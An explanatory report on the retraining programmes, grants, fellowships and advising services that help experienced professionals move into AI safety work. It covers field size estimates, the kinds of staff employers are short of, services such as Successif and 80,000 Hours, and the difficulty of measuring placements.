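# Retraining programmes and transition grants for experienced professionals entering AI safety

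## What routes lead an experienced professional into AI safety work?

Retraining programmes and transition grants help people with established careers in engineering, law, policy, operations and other professions move into AI safety, which is work on reducing serious risks from artificial intelligence. They range from free part-time courses to grants of up to $200,000 that replace a salary. Many also serve students, or people moving into other causes such as biosecurity and global health, so published totals often cover more than experienced professionals entering AI safety.

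In *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours names the main dangers: humanity could lose control of its future to highly capable AI systems, a dangerous group could use such systems to gain unprecedented power and keep it, and malicious actors could use them to design new biological weapons or carry out sophisticated cyberattacks. An AI safety role here means a job or funded position whose main purpose is to reduce these risks. Some people in these roles run experiments on AI models, while others draft technical standards, protect a company's models from theft, or handle a research group's hiring and accounts.

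Stephen McAleese (2025), in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, estimated how many full-time staff worked on safety at each employer he knew of. He put the AI companies Anthropic and Google DeepMind at 40 and 30 technical staff. Governments employ a comparable number, with an estimated 75 people across technical and policy work at the UK AI Security Institute and 50 at the European AI Office. His list also includes non-profits such as METR, which tests what AI models can do (31 people), think tanks such as the Centre for the Governance of AI (40), and university research groups, mostly of fifteen people or fewer. More than half of the technical organisations have five staff or fewer, and employers that small can seldom spare anyone to train a newcomer.

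In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, McAleese counted about 600 full-time equivalents in technical work and 500 in policy, advocacy and other non-technical work in September 2025. His count for 2022 had been 400 altogether. He looked at team pages, LinkedIn and published output, then made an "intuitive guess" for each organisation. He conceded to one reader that he may have overstated the share of some organisations' staff who work on AI safety, while another reader thought the total was far too low. A third pointed out that his estimates for past years rise with each revision, and inferred that he was undercounting the present by 50 to 100%. McAleese replied that a change of method explained part of the rise, so 50 to 100% is probably too large a correction.

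If the field kept growing at the rates he fitted (21% a year for technical staff, about 30% for the rest), it had roughly 1,400 people by the autumn of 2026. Applying the reader's correction in full raises that to between 2,100 and 2,800. 80,000 Hours estimates "only a few thousand people", and its co-founder Benjamin Todd, replying to a reader, was confident that thousands of people, not tens of thousands, work on misaligned AI alone. Weronika Żurek gathered all the evidence she could find on hiring in the field for *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) and found no reliable headcount for 2026. A fair working figure is 1,500 to 3,000. Much of the spread comes from staff at AI companies who do safety work some of the time.

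Żurek also expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish technical research fellowships in 2026, about as many as the whole field employs. Many of these fellows are early in their careers. An experienced professional therefore enters a small, crowded job market whose main entry route suits younger people with research training.

### Five kinds of help

One route is advising, in which an adviser talks one-to-one with a professional about which roles suit their experience and what to do next. Successif, a non-profit for people with five or more years of work experience, is one provider.

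Matching supplies contacts. A headhunter proposes a candidate for a vacancy, or an employer searches a directory of people who want to move.

Courses teach knowledge and some skills, and introduce people to others making the same change. They are usually cohort courses, in which small groups follow a shared timetable with a discussion leader. BlueDot Impact's *Applications open for AGI Safety Fundamentals* describes the course that ran from February to April 2023, with eight weeks of reading and online discussion followed by a four-week project. It took about four hours a week so that people could keep their jobs.

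A fellowship is a fixed-term, usually paid programme of supervised work or research. Fellows mainly gain proof of their ability, because they leave with a finished piece of work and a supervisor who can vouch for it.

Transition grants buy time. The money covers living costs and expenses while someone studies, tests a path or looks for a role.

These routes overlap in practice. BlueDot Impact's larger grants come with regular check-ins and introductions, and Successif runs workshops and peer-support groups alongside its advising.

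### One engineer's route

Nadia, an invented example, is a security engineer with twelve years' experience. She leads a cloud-security team at a bank and has two children at school. She starts reading about AI risk in the evenings and after some months wants to work on it.

Nadia's first difficulty is that she cannot see where she would fit. Successif drew on 102 of the people it advises to list what holds them back. One barrier is that people in neighbouring fields do not realise they could be useful without a background in machine learning. Others are a lack of contacts, a lack of credentials and doubt about one's own competence. An hour with an adviser could show Nadia where she would fit. Many people presumably stop before they get that hour, and no programme can count them because they never fill in a form.

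She takes a course that requires four hours a week for twelve weeks. She can manage this until a major incident at the bank takes up all of March, and this is the second point at which people drop out. If she finishes, she has the vocabulary, a small project and a few dozen acquaintances, but still nothing that shows an employer she can do this particular work.

So Nadia looks at fellowships. Many accept fewer than 3% of applicants, according to Żurek. Larkin's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) cites a roadmap published that May, which gives acceptance rates of 3 to 10% for selective full-time programmes, nearer 20% for part-time remote ones, and only about 1.6% for Anthropic's fellowship for newer researchers. Most fellowships select for research skills, but Nadia has spent her career defending systems. Żurek found very few programmes that prepare people for AI security, though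 a couple fit her. *AI Security Fellowship* describes a four-month, part-time, remote research programme for experienced cybersecurity professionals, and Larkin's map includes M3, a paid fellowship for senior security people. Application windows are short and open once or twice a year, so missing a deadline can delay her by six months.

A grant would let Nadia do without a fellowship. Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding* gives the example of a software engineer who could be funded for three months of independent study to earn certificates in information security. Nadia would propose something more advanced, perhaps a study of how attackers might steal a trained model. BlueDot Impact's *Career Transition Grants* requires full-time work and evidence of concrete recent action, which her course project would help provide. If she found a full-time job during the grant,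 she would return the unspent money. A grant lasting some months would reduce the risk of resigning from the bank, which is the hard part for her, but she would still have no promise of a job at the end.

The last step is matching. A hiring manager finds her in a directory, or an adviser passes her name on, and she gets an interview and then an offer. The job pays less than the bank and is in another city, and she would no longer lead a team. Successif's list of common fears includes the salary cut, the move (worse with a family) and the loss of autonomy in a more junior role. If she declines, the programmes that helped her have no placement to report, even if they did their part well.

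Nadia could also have applied directly to an AI company's security team with her twelve years of experience, without a retraining programme or grant. Some people in her position are hired that way, which makes it hard to know what the programmes and grants achieve.

### From stipends to large grants, 2018 to 2026

Early funding went to technical people. In June 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research non-profit, received a grant of $150,000 for stipends that would let programmers leave their jobs and retrain (Good Ventures, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, 2018). Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025) recommended the grant and noted that MIRI expected each transition to take three to six months. By early 2020 Open Philanthropy was also paying individuals directly. One of them, Cecil Abungu, used the money to move from constitutional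 law to AI governance research over a year.

Courses came next. In 2021 a handful of people at the University of Cambridge wanted to work on AI safety but, according to BlueDot Impact, "couldn't find where to start", because the arguments were scattered across the internet and nobody taught them. They started reading groups. In *Jamie Bernardi since St John's*, Jamie Bernardi recalls that he had needed four years to reach the forefront of the field and thought others should have a faster way in. He planned to run courses alongside his research, but demand was too high for that, and in August 2022 he and his colleagues founded BlueDot Impact. Its first AI safety course that year had 400 participants. By 2026, according to BlueDot Impact's *About us*, more than 10,000 people had taken its courses, a total that includes biosecurity courses and learners of every age.

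Organisations for mid-career professionals appeared at about the same time. Successif started in May 2022 as EA Pathfinder, after its founders noticed that existing career advice was mostly for young people. Charity Entrepreneurship's *High Impact Professionals* (2023) traces the organisation of that name to a 2021 programme for founding new charities. The organisation first raised donations through companies, then decided that working on careers would have more impact (High Impact Professionals, 2024). In 2023 it launched a six-week career programme and a Talent Directory, neither of which is specific to AI.

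Grants to individuals have since grown much larger. The November 2026 version of BlueDot Impact's *Grants* lists 84 Career Transition Grants totalling $5.3 million, an average of about $63,000. One person can receive up to $200,000, more than the entire 2018 grant to MIRI. The smaller Rapid Grants are far more common, with 1,359 averaging about $3,200, though they also pay for events and projects.

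The newest programmes are designed for senior people. *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer* describes the Lateral Workshop, a funded three-day programme in 2026 for experienced professionals considering the move. Anthropic (2026) took applications until 22 November for a residency of six weeks to six months, open to professors, technical founders and staff-level engineers with no background in machine learning. The residency pays at a rate of $350,000 to $500,000 a year, which largely removes the salary cut as an obstacle for the few who get in, at least until the residency ends.

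### Completion, placement and counterfactual

A programme's completion rate is the share of entrants who met its conditions for finishing. A placement is a known case of someone taking a role after using a service, whether or not the service caused it. The placement rate is the number of placements divided by the number of participants. The counterfactual is what would have happened to the same person or vacancy without the programme, and the programme's counterfactual effect is the difference between that and what did happen.

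Suppose 100 professionals start a course and 80 finish. The completion rate is 80%. A year later 30 of the original 100 hold AI safety roles, which gives a placement rate of 30%. Now imagine the same year with the course cancelled. These people were already reading, applying and talking to employers when they signed up, and 22 of them find AI safety roles anyway. The course caused a net 8 moves:

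30 placements − 22 that would have happened anyway = 8 moves caused by the course

Only about a quarter of the placements resulted from the programme. Nobody can observe how many people would have been placed without it, so the figure of 22 is an estimate. An evaluator can base the estimate on similar people who did not take part, such as applicants who narrowly missed a place, but if the programme picked the stronger candidates, some of the gap between the groups was there from the start. Asking participants what they would have done otherwise is cheaper, but it relies on their answers being accurate.

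Counting only the people who would not have entered the field without a grant or course leaves out the benefit of others entering sooner. Bryce Cai, who had co-founded a computational biology start-up and now works on AI and biosecurity, told Coefficient Giving that his transition would have come several months later without its grant. If ten of the 22 people in the example moved six months sooner because of the course, the field also gained five person-years of work. But the count can overstate the gain from the 8, because an employer who hires one of them usually had a second choice. Where that person was nearly as good, the field gained much less than a full worker.

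Funders differ on how much an applicant must need the grant. Coefficient Giving looks for applicants who cannot find enough money elsewhere, or who could get it only with serious conditions attached. BlueDot Impact will fund someone who would have moved into the field anyway, if the grant changes the timing, ambition or quality of the move.

High Impact Professionals' notices leave it unclear whether 359 people started its accelerator programme or completed it. *Applications Open for HIP's Impact Accelerator Program* reports that 79 of 359 participants had moved into high-impact careers, while *Applications open for Impact Accelerator Program* reports that 359 people had completed the programme and 76 had moved. The rate is 21 or 22% either way, but if 359 is the number who finished, the rate among those who started could be lower. Both notices also count moves into every cause, not just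 AI safety. Separately, High Impact Professionals knew of 12 hires through its directory in 2024 and expected the true number to be higher, since not everyone reports back.

A high placement rate may reflect whom a programme admits more than what it does for them. A fellowship that admits only people on the verge of a job offer could place 80% of them while making little difference. Żurek points out that when a fellowship admits people less committed to the field, fewer of them may stay in AI safety, but the programme has more room to make the difference for those who do.

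## Which experienced people are AI safety employers short of?

AI safety employers struggle most to find people who can already lead work and also know the field. They report shortages of such people among research managers, heads of operations, security engineers, grantmakers, and people who understand both AI and government. Nearly all the evidence comes from asking employers, and it is much better for technical research than for policy.

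*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* draws on about three years of published posts about hiring, which Żurek gathered in late April 2026, and on five interviews with senior operations staff. Żurek had been around the field for only four months and warns that the review relies heavily on a few organisations that publish a lot. One of them is MATS, which runs the best-known fellowship for technical safety research. In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman conducted 23 interviews for MATS with hiring managers, research leads and funders, and wrote up impressions rather than counts. MATS chose the organisations, most of which do technical work.

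A smaller set of interviews covers generalists, the people who run operations, programmes and teams. Two generalists trying to enter the field approached about 20 organisations, and twelve replied. Their first findings are based on seven conversations, two with the same person, and one written answer. Most of these organisations work on governance or on building up the field.

### Research managers and mentors

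Teichman's interviewees reported that a senior researcher can supervise only a limited number of juniors before the quality of the work falls. If the limit is four, a group with three senior researchers can take only twelve juniors, however much money it has. Organisations in this position hire only people who need little supervision. They also trust a reference from a researcher they know far more than a degree, an interview or even a publication, because they have no time to help a bad hire improve.

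The founder of METR, the non-profit that tests AI models, told Business Insider that METR could raise enough money to grow several times over but cannot find the people, even with salaries of up to $503,000. This comes from 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese report of the article. Some larger organisations, by contrast, told MATS that they could absorb more people but that internal headcount limits stopped them.

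Research managers could relieve the pressure, and Żurek's review lists them among the hardest people to find. They do not need to be outstanding researchers, so the job should be open to people who have managed technical teams elsewhere. But employers disagree about whether they need a research background. In the generalist interviews, one person thought a strong project manager without one would struggle, while another thought such a person could learn enough in weeks.

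AI companies also need senior software engineers who can turn safety research into working products without making a model worse at coding or at following instructions. MATS found that years in the software industry are the right preparation for these jobs, but that the companies mostly fill them from their own engineering staff.

### Senior operations staff

Organisations can usually hire outsiders for finance and legal work, but for programme management or recruitment they tend to want someone who already knows AI safety. Żurek found heads of operations and chiefs of staff especially scarce, and an organisation that lacks one may be unable to take on more researchers. Leaders of AI safety organisations surveyed by 80,000 Hours also named chiefs of staff among the hardest people to find (Conor Barnes, *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For*, 2025).

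The head of one small, established research organisation, however, told the generalist interviewers that operations hiring was not a serious problem there, because a personal referral had filled the latest vacancy. Referrals probably hide part of the shortage, since they help employers with good networks while others have to run open searches.

Job advertisements give a rough idea of what leadership roles require. Żurek (2026), in *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI*, counted the skills that 80,000 Hours had attached to three years of vacancies on its job board. Of 349 leadership posts, 52% were tagged with management and fewer than 9% with research. Advertisements measure demand but not supply, so a skill in high demand may not be scarce. Senior jobs are probably under-represented, since employers fill many of them privately. There were few openings for lawyers and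 accountants, with 44 postings tagged with legal skills and 43 with finance (about 1.2% each). Most of the legal postings were also tagged with policy skills.

### Security specialists

Information security was the most common requirement in the 645 job postings that Żurek counted from six AI companies, appearing in 49% of them. Software engineering appeared in 39% and research in 37%.

Abbey Chaver's *The AI Infrastructure Security Shortlist*, written for Coefficient Giving, covers neglected problems such as preventing the theft of AI models and stopping AI systems from running where nobody has authorised them. Chaver found that about 120 people had made significant contributions to this work, equivalent to perhaps 40 to 60 working full time. The greatest need was for mid-career security engineers from AI companies, the largest cloud providers or national security, along with engineers who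 know AI hardware and people who can write technical standards. Chaver describes the investigation as relatively shallow, but Coefficient Giving's *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* also lists AI security among the areas where gaps persist because funders receive too few promising applications.

Nadia, the hypothetical security engineer at a bank, has the seniority that Chaver describes but comes from a different industry. She would have to show that defending a bank's cloud systems prepares her to defend an AI company's. Demand could also change before she enters the field, because AI models are becoming good at security work. Żurek looked for a forecast of how that will affect hiring and found none.

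### Technical knowledge, policy knowledge and political skill

Many technically strong candidates do not know which government agencies exist, how Congress differs from the executive branch or how officials make policy. Teichman's governance interviewees wanted people who had learned this inside government, because much of it is hard to pick up from reading. They also valued political skills such as building relationships with opponents and accepting partial wins.

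Żurek saw unpublished data suggesting a need for people who combine technical and policy knowledge and for experienced political operators, but found almost nothing public on what governance organisations need now. The fullest source dated from 2023. The shortage of political operators has the weakest evidence of any in this section.

The case for people with combined knowledge has since become stronger. *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, November 2026) reports on proposals to make AI companies submit to outside audits. Illinois passed a light version in July. A bill before the Massachusetts legislature would require yearly compliance audits and an independent assessment of catastrophic risk roughly every four months. Auditors would have to examine both a company's models and its governance, and the people Irwin interviewed doubted that enough candidates could do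 both. Government has a similar gap. LawAI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) describes the US government's expert AI teams as typically small, overextended and short of the range of expertise that a major AI crisis would demand.

Location and nationality make these jobs harder to fill. Policy staff often have to live in Washington or Brussels, and some government posts require citizenship, a security clearance or a particular degree. This may be why Barnes's respondents had trouble finding European citizens who know about AI. They also had trouble finding Mandarin speakers and people with policy experience, though one to three years of it was apparently plenty.

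### Grantmakers

A grantmaker looks for projects worth funding, judges the people behind them and often recruits founders for projects that do not yet exist. Żurek cites an estimate that only 30 to 60 people worldwide do this for AI safety. In spring 2026 Coefficient Giving set out to hire at least ten grantmakers and senior generalists to help distribute around $1 billion that year across AI safety and biosecurity. Luke Muehlhauser, who leads one of its teams, wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (lukeprog, 2026) that Coefficient Giving routinely hires fewer people than planned in its hiring rounds. It had just extended the application deadline because too few people had applied.

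The writer Scott Alexander objected that such appeals draw thousands of applicants whom the employer never had in mind. Alexander had understood from another grantmaker, Julian Hazell, that the job needed six or more years of experience. Muehlhauser replied that recent graduates had done well in generalist grantmaking posts, but that a team can take on only so many before it needs more experienced managers. Hazell agreed that senior people were the tighter constraint. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* sets a higher bar for newcomers, warning that candidates will struggle to get in unless they know AI safety well and also have a solid professional record. (80,000 Hours discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder.)

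Marcus Abramovitch, another commenter, doubted that there was a shortage of grantmakers. He argued that with about 1,400 people in the field and 50 grantmakers, there are 28 people per grantmaker, many of whom work for companies or governments and need no grant. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that grantmakers spend more time creating new organisations than reviewing existing ones. Both can be right. To distribute $1 billion a year, 50 grantmakers would each have to place $20 million, and Coefficient Giving reports that many of its grantmakers place more than $50 million in their first year. How many more grantmakers the field needs depends largely on how closely funders want to investigate each grant and how actively they want to recruit founders.

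### Why hundreds of applicants can leave a vacancy open

In 2026, the organisers of the Generator Residency, a three-month programme for generalists, informally asked AI safety employers about hiring. They heard that a research vacancy often attracts dozens of qualified applicants, while a vacancy outside research might attract hundreds of applicants, of whom zero to five meet the core requirements.

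Employers want people with both experience and knowledge of the field, but most applicants have only one. Suppose 300 people apply to be head of operations, of whom 90 have run operations before and 30 know AI safety well. If the two were unrelated, about nine applicants would have both. But most people who know AI safety are young, and few young people have run operations, so only two or three applicants might have both. Żurek describes the remaining choice as "well-aligned juniors or unaligned seniors", where "aligned" means committed to reducing AI risk.

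Training programmes mostly add to the supply of researchers. Between 2,000 and 2,500 research fellows are due to finish in 2026, while the organisers of the Generator Residency expected only about 300 people to come from roughly seven fellowships for other kinds of work. The resulting ratio of seven or eight to one is approximate, partly because Żurek applies the larger figure to technical research alone and guesses that governance fellowships produce some hundreds more. The count also dates from spring, and by November Larkin's map included new openings for senior security professionals, technical people moving into policy, and operations and communications staff. The figure of 300 doesn't measure the supply of experienced people either, since the Generator Residency itself was intended largely to help capable junior people gain skills and credentials.

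The way some employers hire probably makes the shortage worse. Most employers in the generalist interviews relied on personal connections. Managers who have spent their careers in AI safety can find it hard to judge a background in consulting or government, and they may mistake unfamiliarity with the field's vocabulary for a lack of commitment.

How much this matters depends on how long an outsider takes to learn the field. Several interviewees thought a competent senior professional could reach a working level in weeks, whereas professional judgement takes years to build. One organisation had hired such a person with no AI safety experience and was delighted with the result. Chris, a commenter who had run a regional AI safety group, doubted anyone could learn so fast without a lot of individual mentoring, and worried that people who never grasp the field's strategic disagreements would be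 hard to promote. If the interviewees are right, a short course could make many experienced professionals employable. One successful hire is too little evidence to settle the question, but employers could try more such hires cheaply.

### Will automation favour senior people?

Some teams at AI companies told MATS that their way of working had "completely changed" in three years, with AI agents now building entire software features. Senior engineers got more out of the agents because they noticed and corrected badly designed code, while junior engineers often accepted code that someone later had to rewrite. The organisations expected to need fewer juniors for technical work within two to five years, and more people who can decide what to research, direct AI systems and deal with other people.

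These are forecasts from a small group, and AI has advanced since late 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found fast progress in the abilities that matter for AI research (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). That makes a fall in junior technical work more likely, perhaps sooner than the interviewees thought. Senior researchers may also lose their advantage if models learn to choose good experiments and judge designs. Managing staff and knowing how a government department works will probably hold their value longer. MATS has not formally checked its 2024 forecasts, though Teichman's impression was that they had been right in direction.

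Several of the people describing these shortages run programmes that would fill them. BlueDot's *We asked AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* draws on conversations with more than ten hiring managers and ends by recommending BlueDot's own course. The organisers of the Generator Residency were recruiting for it when they described the lack of generalists, and the two generalist interviewers had initially hoped to create a fellowship for people like themselves. MATS has less to gain from its claims, since it has trained many junior researchers and reported that demand for junior work would fall.

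Employers in these surveys who ask for senior people do not always require long experience. BlueDot's hiring managers wanted someone who could take charge of a project with little help, and a few impressive projects could demonstrate that just as well as years in a job. Outside technical research, several of Barnes's respondents would hire someone with one to three years of relevant experience and an AI safety course or fellowship.

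## What does one-to-one career advising do for a mid-career professional?

A career adviser can help an experienced professional choose a target role, meet people who already do that work and keep going after rejections. Successif may support one person for months, while 80,000 Hours often speaks to someone only once. How often advising leads to an AI safety job is unknown. Advisers publish session counts, ratings and success stories, but apparently none who serves mid-career people publishes the share of advisees who moved into the field.

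### How Successif came to specialise in AI risk

When Successif began in 2022 as EA Pathfinder, it advised people on six causes. (EA stands for effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good.) Successif told a reader in 2023 that, of 102 early advisees, 44 had said they were interested in global health when they applied and 38 in AI safety. Applicants could name more than one cause.

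In October 2023, Successif opened an AI risk programme and began reserving its one-to-one sessions mainly for participants. Everyone else could still join peer support and group coaching. Successif thought the dangers might arrive soon, and that mid-career professionals could start useful work without years of study. It also expected them to manage and mentor younger colleagues, and employers later told MATS they lacked people who could do this.

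Successif does its own job-market research to work out which AI jobs matter. Its staff read organisations' strategy documents, interview people who work in AI and follow changes in law, politics and technology. They keep a database of promising types of role, which covers the tasks, the skills and background required, the organisations where each role could do most good, common interview questions and a way to assess a candidate's fit. Successif has published only part of the database because it did not want to help people with no interest in reducing risk win the same jobs. That makes sense for the interview questions, but it means outsiders can't check whether Successif is steering people towards the right roles.

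Open Philanthropy has been a major funder of Successif since February 2023. Its records show two early grants totalling $778,570, and it recommended another $1,149,000 over two years from 2024. A further $227,000 in June 2025 was for a separate consulting programme that helps AI safety organisations improve their management (Good Ventures, *Successif — AI Safety Management Consulting*, 2025). The two-year grant should run out during 2026. *Advisors*, a directory of people and organisations that offer free guidance calls, listed Successif as active on 16 March 2026.

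### From application to job offer

Successif charges nothing and requires applicants to have five years of work experience. Those years can come from several unrelated jobs, but years spent on a PhD generally do not count. Successif also looks for competence, motivation, signs of initiative and a commitment to preventing catastrophic risks.

An adviser with a suitable background then discusses what the advisee does well, what they enjoy, what someone would pay them for and where the need is greatest. They look for ways to build on existing strengths, even if that means a less direct route. Someone who wants to audit AI systems for catastrophic risks might first take an ordinary auditing job, then apply for the specialised one with a stronger record. A count of placements would leave this person out for years, even if the advice was good.

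Adviser and advisee agree on specific actions and check progress at the next session. Between sessions, the advisee can attend group workshops and join an online community of people making similar moves. Successif's *Career transition strategies* describes one workshop that covers typical difficulties, step-by-step planning and AI-specific resources. In 2023 Successif also announced self-guided training in media work, policy advocacy, policy analysis and governance research, with an exam at the end. Its 2025 description of the advising service does not mention this training.

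Once the advisee starts applying, the adviser comments on application materials, runs mock interviews and helps them prepare for conferences. Successif may also introduce them to an employer or a training programme. Advisees do the networking and applying themselves, and Successif does not promise them a job.

Successif had held over 400 advising sessions with more than 200 people by July 2025, according to its *Challenges from Career Transitions and What To Expect From Advising*. Successif describes advising as an ongoing relationship that lasts throughout the transition, but the average was about two sessions per person, so many advisees must have had only one or two.

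The same article gives four examples of where advisees ended up. A school principal with project-management experience was offered a job as research manager at an AI governance think tank, and a consultant became a research manager at a technical organisation. An engineer was offered a communications role, and a digital designer became a project director. Employers disagree over whether research managers need a research background, but at least two organisations were apparently willing to choose people from other professions. Successif does not report how either of them performed in the role.

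### What holds experienced people back

Some obstacles are practical, such as missing contacts and a lower salary, but Successif spends much of its article on psychological ones. People who were experts in their old field suddenly feel like beginners, and some decide they are too old or not clever enough. Others feel guilty towards their family, team or employer for wanting to leave.

A surprising number of mid-career professionals mainly want someone to tell them they may go ahead. Successif calls this "giving permission" and considers it the easiest way to help. For example, an advisor might tell someone they can leave a corporate job or contact a person they admire. Successif also found that women often applied for jobs below their level, and it started workshops for women on presenting their accomplishments. Based on a preliminary evaluation, it judged that the first workshop had helped.

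Many advisees send a few applications, have a couple of introductory calls and get discouraged when nothing comes of them. But with so many applicants for each vacancy, a few attempts will usually fail. If a well-qualified person had a 3% chance with each application, five applications would give them a 14% chance of at least one offer, and thirty would give them a 60% chance. One of Successif's successful advisees made the failures easier to bear by setting monthly targets for them, such as five rejected applications and five unanswered LinkedIn messages.

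### Dividing time between study, networking and applications

Successif warns that study can become a way to avoid applying. Reading and taking courses feel safer than contacting strangers and sending applications, which can lead to rejection. Many professionals also believe they must become technical experts before they can apply. Successif advises them to look up what their target role requires, study only what they lack, and put more effort into work that others can see, such as an article, a replication of a published paper or a short project for an organisation.

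It also recommends networking over mass applications, arguing that conversations are far more effective than applying for twenty jobs that each have hundreds of applicants. One advisee talked to about 100 people before finding a role that suited them, and the conversations led to a referral. Others have needed only a few conversations. At 45 minutes each, including preparation, 100 conversations take 75 hours, or more than four months at four hours a week.

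Another advisee volunteered for four organisations, offering experience in managing people and evaluating impact. The commitments ranged from a single two-hour workshop to an hour a week for three months. None of the organisations had advertised for help, and the advisee approached each with a specific proposal for a problem it had. The volunteering led to a seat on the advisory board of an AI safety organisation, which is a useful connection but probably not a job.

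These stories are about people who succeeded. Successif does not report how many others had dozens of conversations without success, so the stories can't show how well networking works. The generalist interviews are better evidence that it helps, since most of the employers interviewed relied on personal connections when hiring. Successif also says that about half of new jobs in the United States are never advertised, but it gives no source.

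The warning about study applies to some people more than others. If a lawyer or an operations manager can learn the field in weeks, as some employers believe, further courses would add little. But for someone who wants to do technical research and has never trained a model, months of study may be the only way to get the necessary skills.

Successif does not recommend a number of hours for each activity. For Nadia, the security engineer, a sensible plan for five hours a week over twelve weeks might be:

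| Activity | Hours | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Study | 10 | Knows how AI companies protect their models and where this differs from banking |
| Visible work | 20 | One short public analysis of a security problem |
| Conversations | 20 | About 25 people, mostly in AI security |
| Applications | 10 | Two or three, each written for the particular job |

A twelve-week course at four hours a week would take 48 of these 60 hours. If Nadia takes one, she should start the conversations during the course, because Successif warns against waiting until you feel ready.

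### A single call with 80,000 Hours

80,000 Hours advises both students and experienced professionals, on a much larger scale. In 2024 it received 9,444 applications for advising and held 1,317 calls, about one call for every seven applications. In 2020 the ratio was closer to one in three. 80,000 Hours has since raised its bar for accepting applicants, which reduced calls by about 20%. Its four advisers aimed to hold roughly 300 calls in the first quarter of 2026, according to its *Half-year update*. 80,000 Hours does not break these totals down by career stage or cause, so the number of mid-career applicants and advisees is unknown.

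The application takes about ten minutes. According to 80,000 Hours' *Get free, personalised advice on your highest-impact career*, an automated system reviews it first, using criteria that staff developed from reading more than 20,000 applications. If the system predicts with very high confidence that staff would agree with its decision, the decision can stand without human review, though applicants may ask for another review. 80,000 Hours is much more likely to accept people who have read or listened to some of its material, so an engineer who has only just heard about AI risk would do well to read some of it before applying.

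On the call, the adviser goes through the person's options, suggests next steps and may introduce them to experts or hiring managers. The adviser sometimes stays in touch afterwards. 80,000 Hours welcomes people late in their careers, because the organisations it works with often want experience. It also runs a job board and a headhunting service, so an adviser may know of a suitable vacancy.

A single call is enough for someone who mainly needs an introduction or a second opinion on a plan. People who keep postponing their applications would probably gain more from Successif's repeated check-ins. Both services are free, so there is little reason not to apply to both.

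80,000 Hours also offers an AI adviser, which was in testing in late 2025 and is now open to everyone without an application. *AI Uplift for Careers (Free 80,000 Hours Career advising without an application)* (Addison, Luca and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot that runs on Anthropic's Claude Fable model. It can search the job board, remember a user's plans and send emails about deadlines. The developers tested it on scenarios in which a user correctly suspects that a job is out of reach, to make sure it would not offer empty encouragement. They still call it experimental. Addison has seen it give poorly calibrated answers and suggests discussing its conclusions with a friend or mentor.

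The chatbot is the obvious substitute for people whom 80,000 Hours turns down. It can't recommend them to a hiring manager based on knowing them personally, but they can add their details to the database that the headhunters search.

### Advisers for particular professions and countries

Probably Good, another free service, helps people think of possible careers, compare them and plan next steps. *Relaunching our 1:1 career advising service*, apparently its own announcement, invites people at any career stage who are interested in a range of causes. Probably Good is therefore a better fit for a professional who has not yet decided to work on AI, while Successif suits those who have.

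Policy advice tends to be local, because each government recruits in its own way. In the UK, Impactful Government Careers advises civil servants and people who want to join them. *Advisors* also lists Safe AI Germany, whose Pivot Track offers individual strategy advice to mid-career and senior professionals in Germany. Impactful Policy Careers supports professionals who want EU government posts, according to Coefficient Giving's *Going Bigger* (2026). The British and EU services are not specific to AI. Successif covers AI policy among other fields, and at a joint event described in BlueDot Impact's *Inside Successif*, its advisers held separate group meetings for people interested in policy and people interested in technical work.

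None of the directory's 19 active entries specialises in AI security, which is strange given how many security vacancies AI companies advertise. Nadia would have to rely on a general adviser to introduce her to security staff, who could then tell her how much of her experience carries over.

Arkose specialised in advising machine-learning professionals until 2025. It emailed 200 to 500 of them a week to offer a call, and about 2.3% responded. Arkose could therefore reach experts who had never considered AI safety work, whereas Successif and 80,000 Hours mostly wait for people to apply. Between December 2023 and June 2025, Arkose spoke to 311 professionals, for 37 minutes on average, and 96% of them had only one call. It then closed because it could not raise money. It had applied to all the major funders of this kind of work, and they gave almost no explanation for rejecting it.

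### Why a good rating is not evidence of a career change

People who had a call with 80,000 Hours in 2024 rated its usefulness at 6.03 out of 7 on average. The average had stayed between 5.88 and 6.03 since 2020 while the number of calls rose more than fourfold, so quality appears to have held up.

A rating measures what someone thought of a conversation, and doesn't show whether they later changed jobs. A call might also have been useful because it persuaded someone to stay where they were. Addison and colleagues report that users gave the chatbot an average of 6.0 out of 7 in 911 responses, and that the request for a rating appears after its fourth message. This score is almost the same as for a call with a human adviser, though hardly anyone can have changed career by that point in the chat.

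80,000 Hours also reports that 76% of the people it has advised said they had changed their career plans to something with more impact. This is closer to the outcome that matters, but people who change their plans may not change jobs, and the figure covers every cause and career stage. 80,000 Hours does not give a response rate for this figure. Arkose received feedback from 52% of the professionals it called, and 78% of those who responded said the call had accelerated their involvement in AI safety. Only about 41% of everyone Arkose called are therefore known to have said this, and they were responding immediately after the call.

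Successif has published even less about results. It has interviewed 24 past advisees in depth and runs an anonymous survey twice a year, so it may well know how many found AI safety roles. In 2023, one reader asked for data on its programmes' effects, and another wanted to see whether coaching that people found helpful would also change their careers. Successif does not appear to have published a placement count since then.

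Without a public count of the advisees who moved into AI safety roles, nobody outside Successif can calculate its placement rate or cost per placement. As a rough example, suppose Successif had spent $1.4 million of its grants by July 2025, or about $7,000 for each of 200 advisees. (Some of that money would have paid for research and workshops.) If 10% of advisees had moved into AI safety roles, each placement would have cost $70,000, slightly more than BlueDot Impact's average Career Transition Grant. At 40%, each would have cost $17,500. If half of those people would have moved without advice, Successif would have spent twice as much for each move it caused.

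In an older exchange, *How do you decide who to advise?*, an 80,000 Hours staff member explained how the team tried to trace the results of its advising. Each year it contacted people who seemed to have made a significant change of plan, and it followed the most important cases for years. This method finds successes but can't show what share of all advisees they represent. Whether advising works remains an open question inside the organisation, since its May 2026 advertisement for new advisers, *Open position*, lists analysing this among the tasks they might take on.

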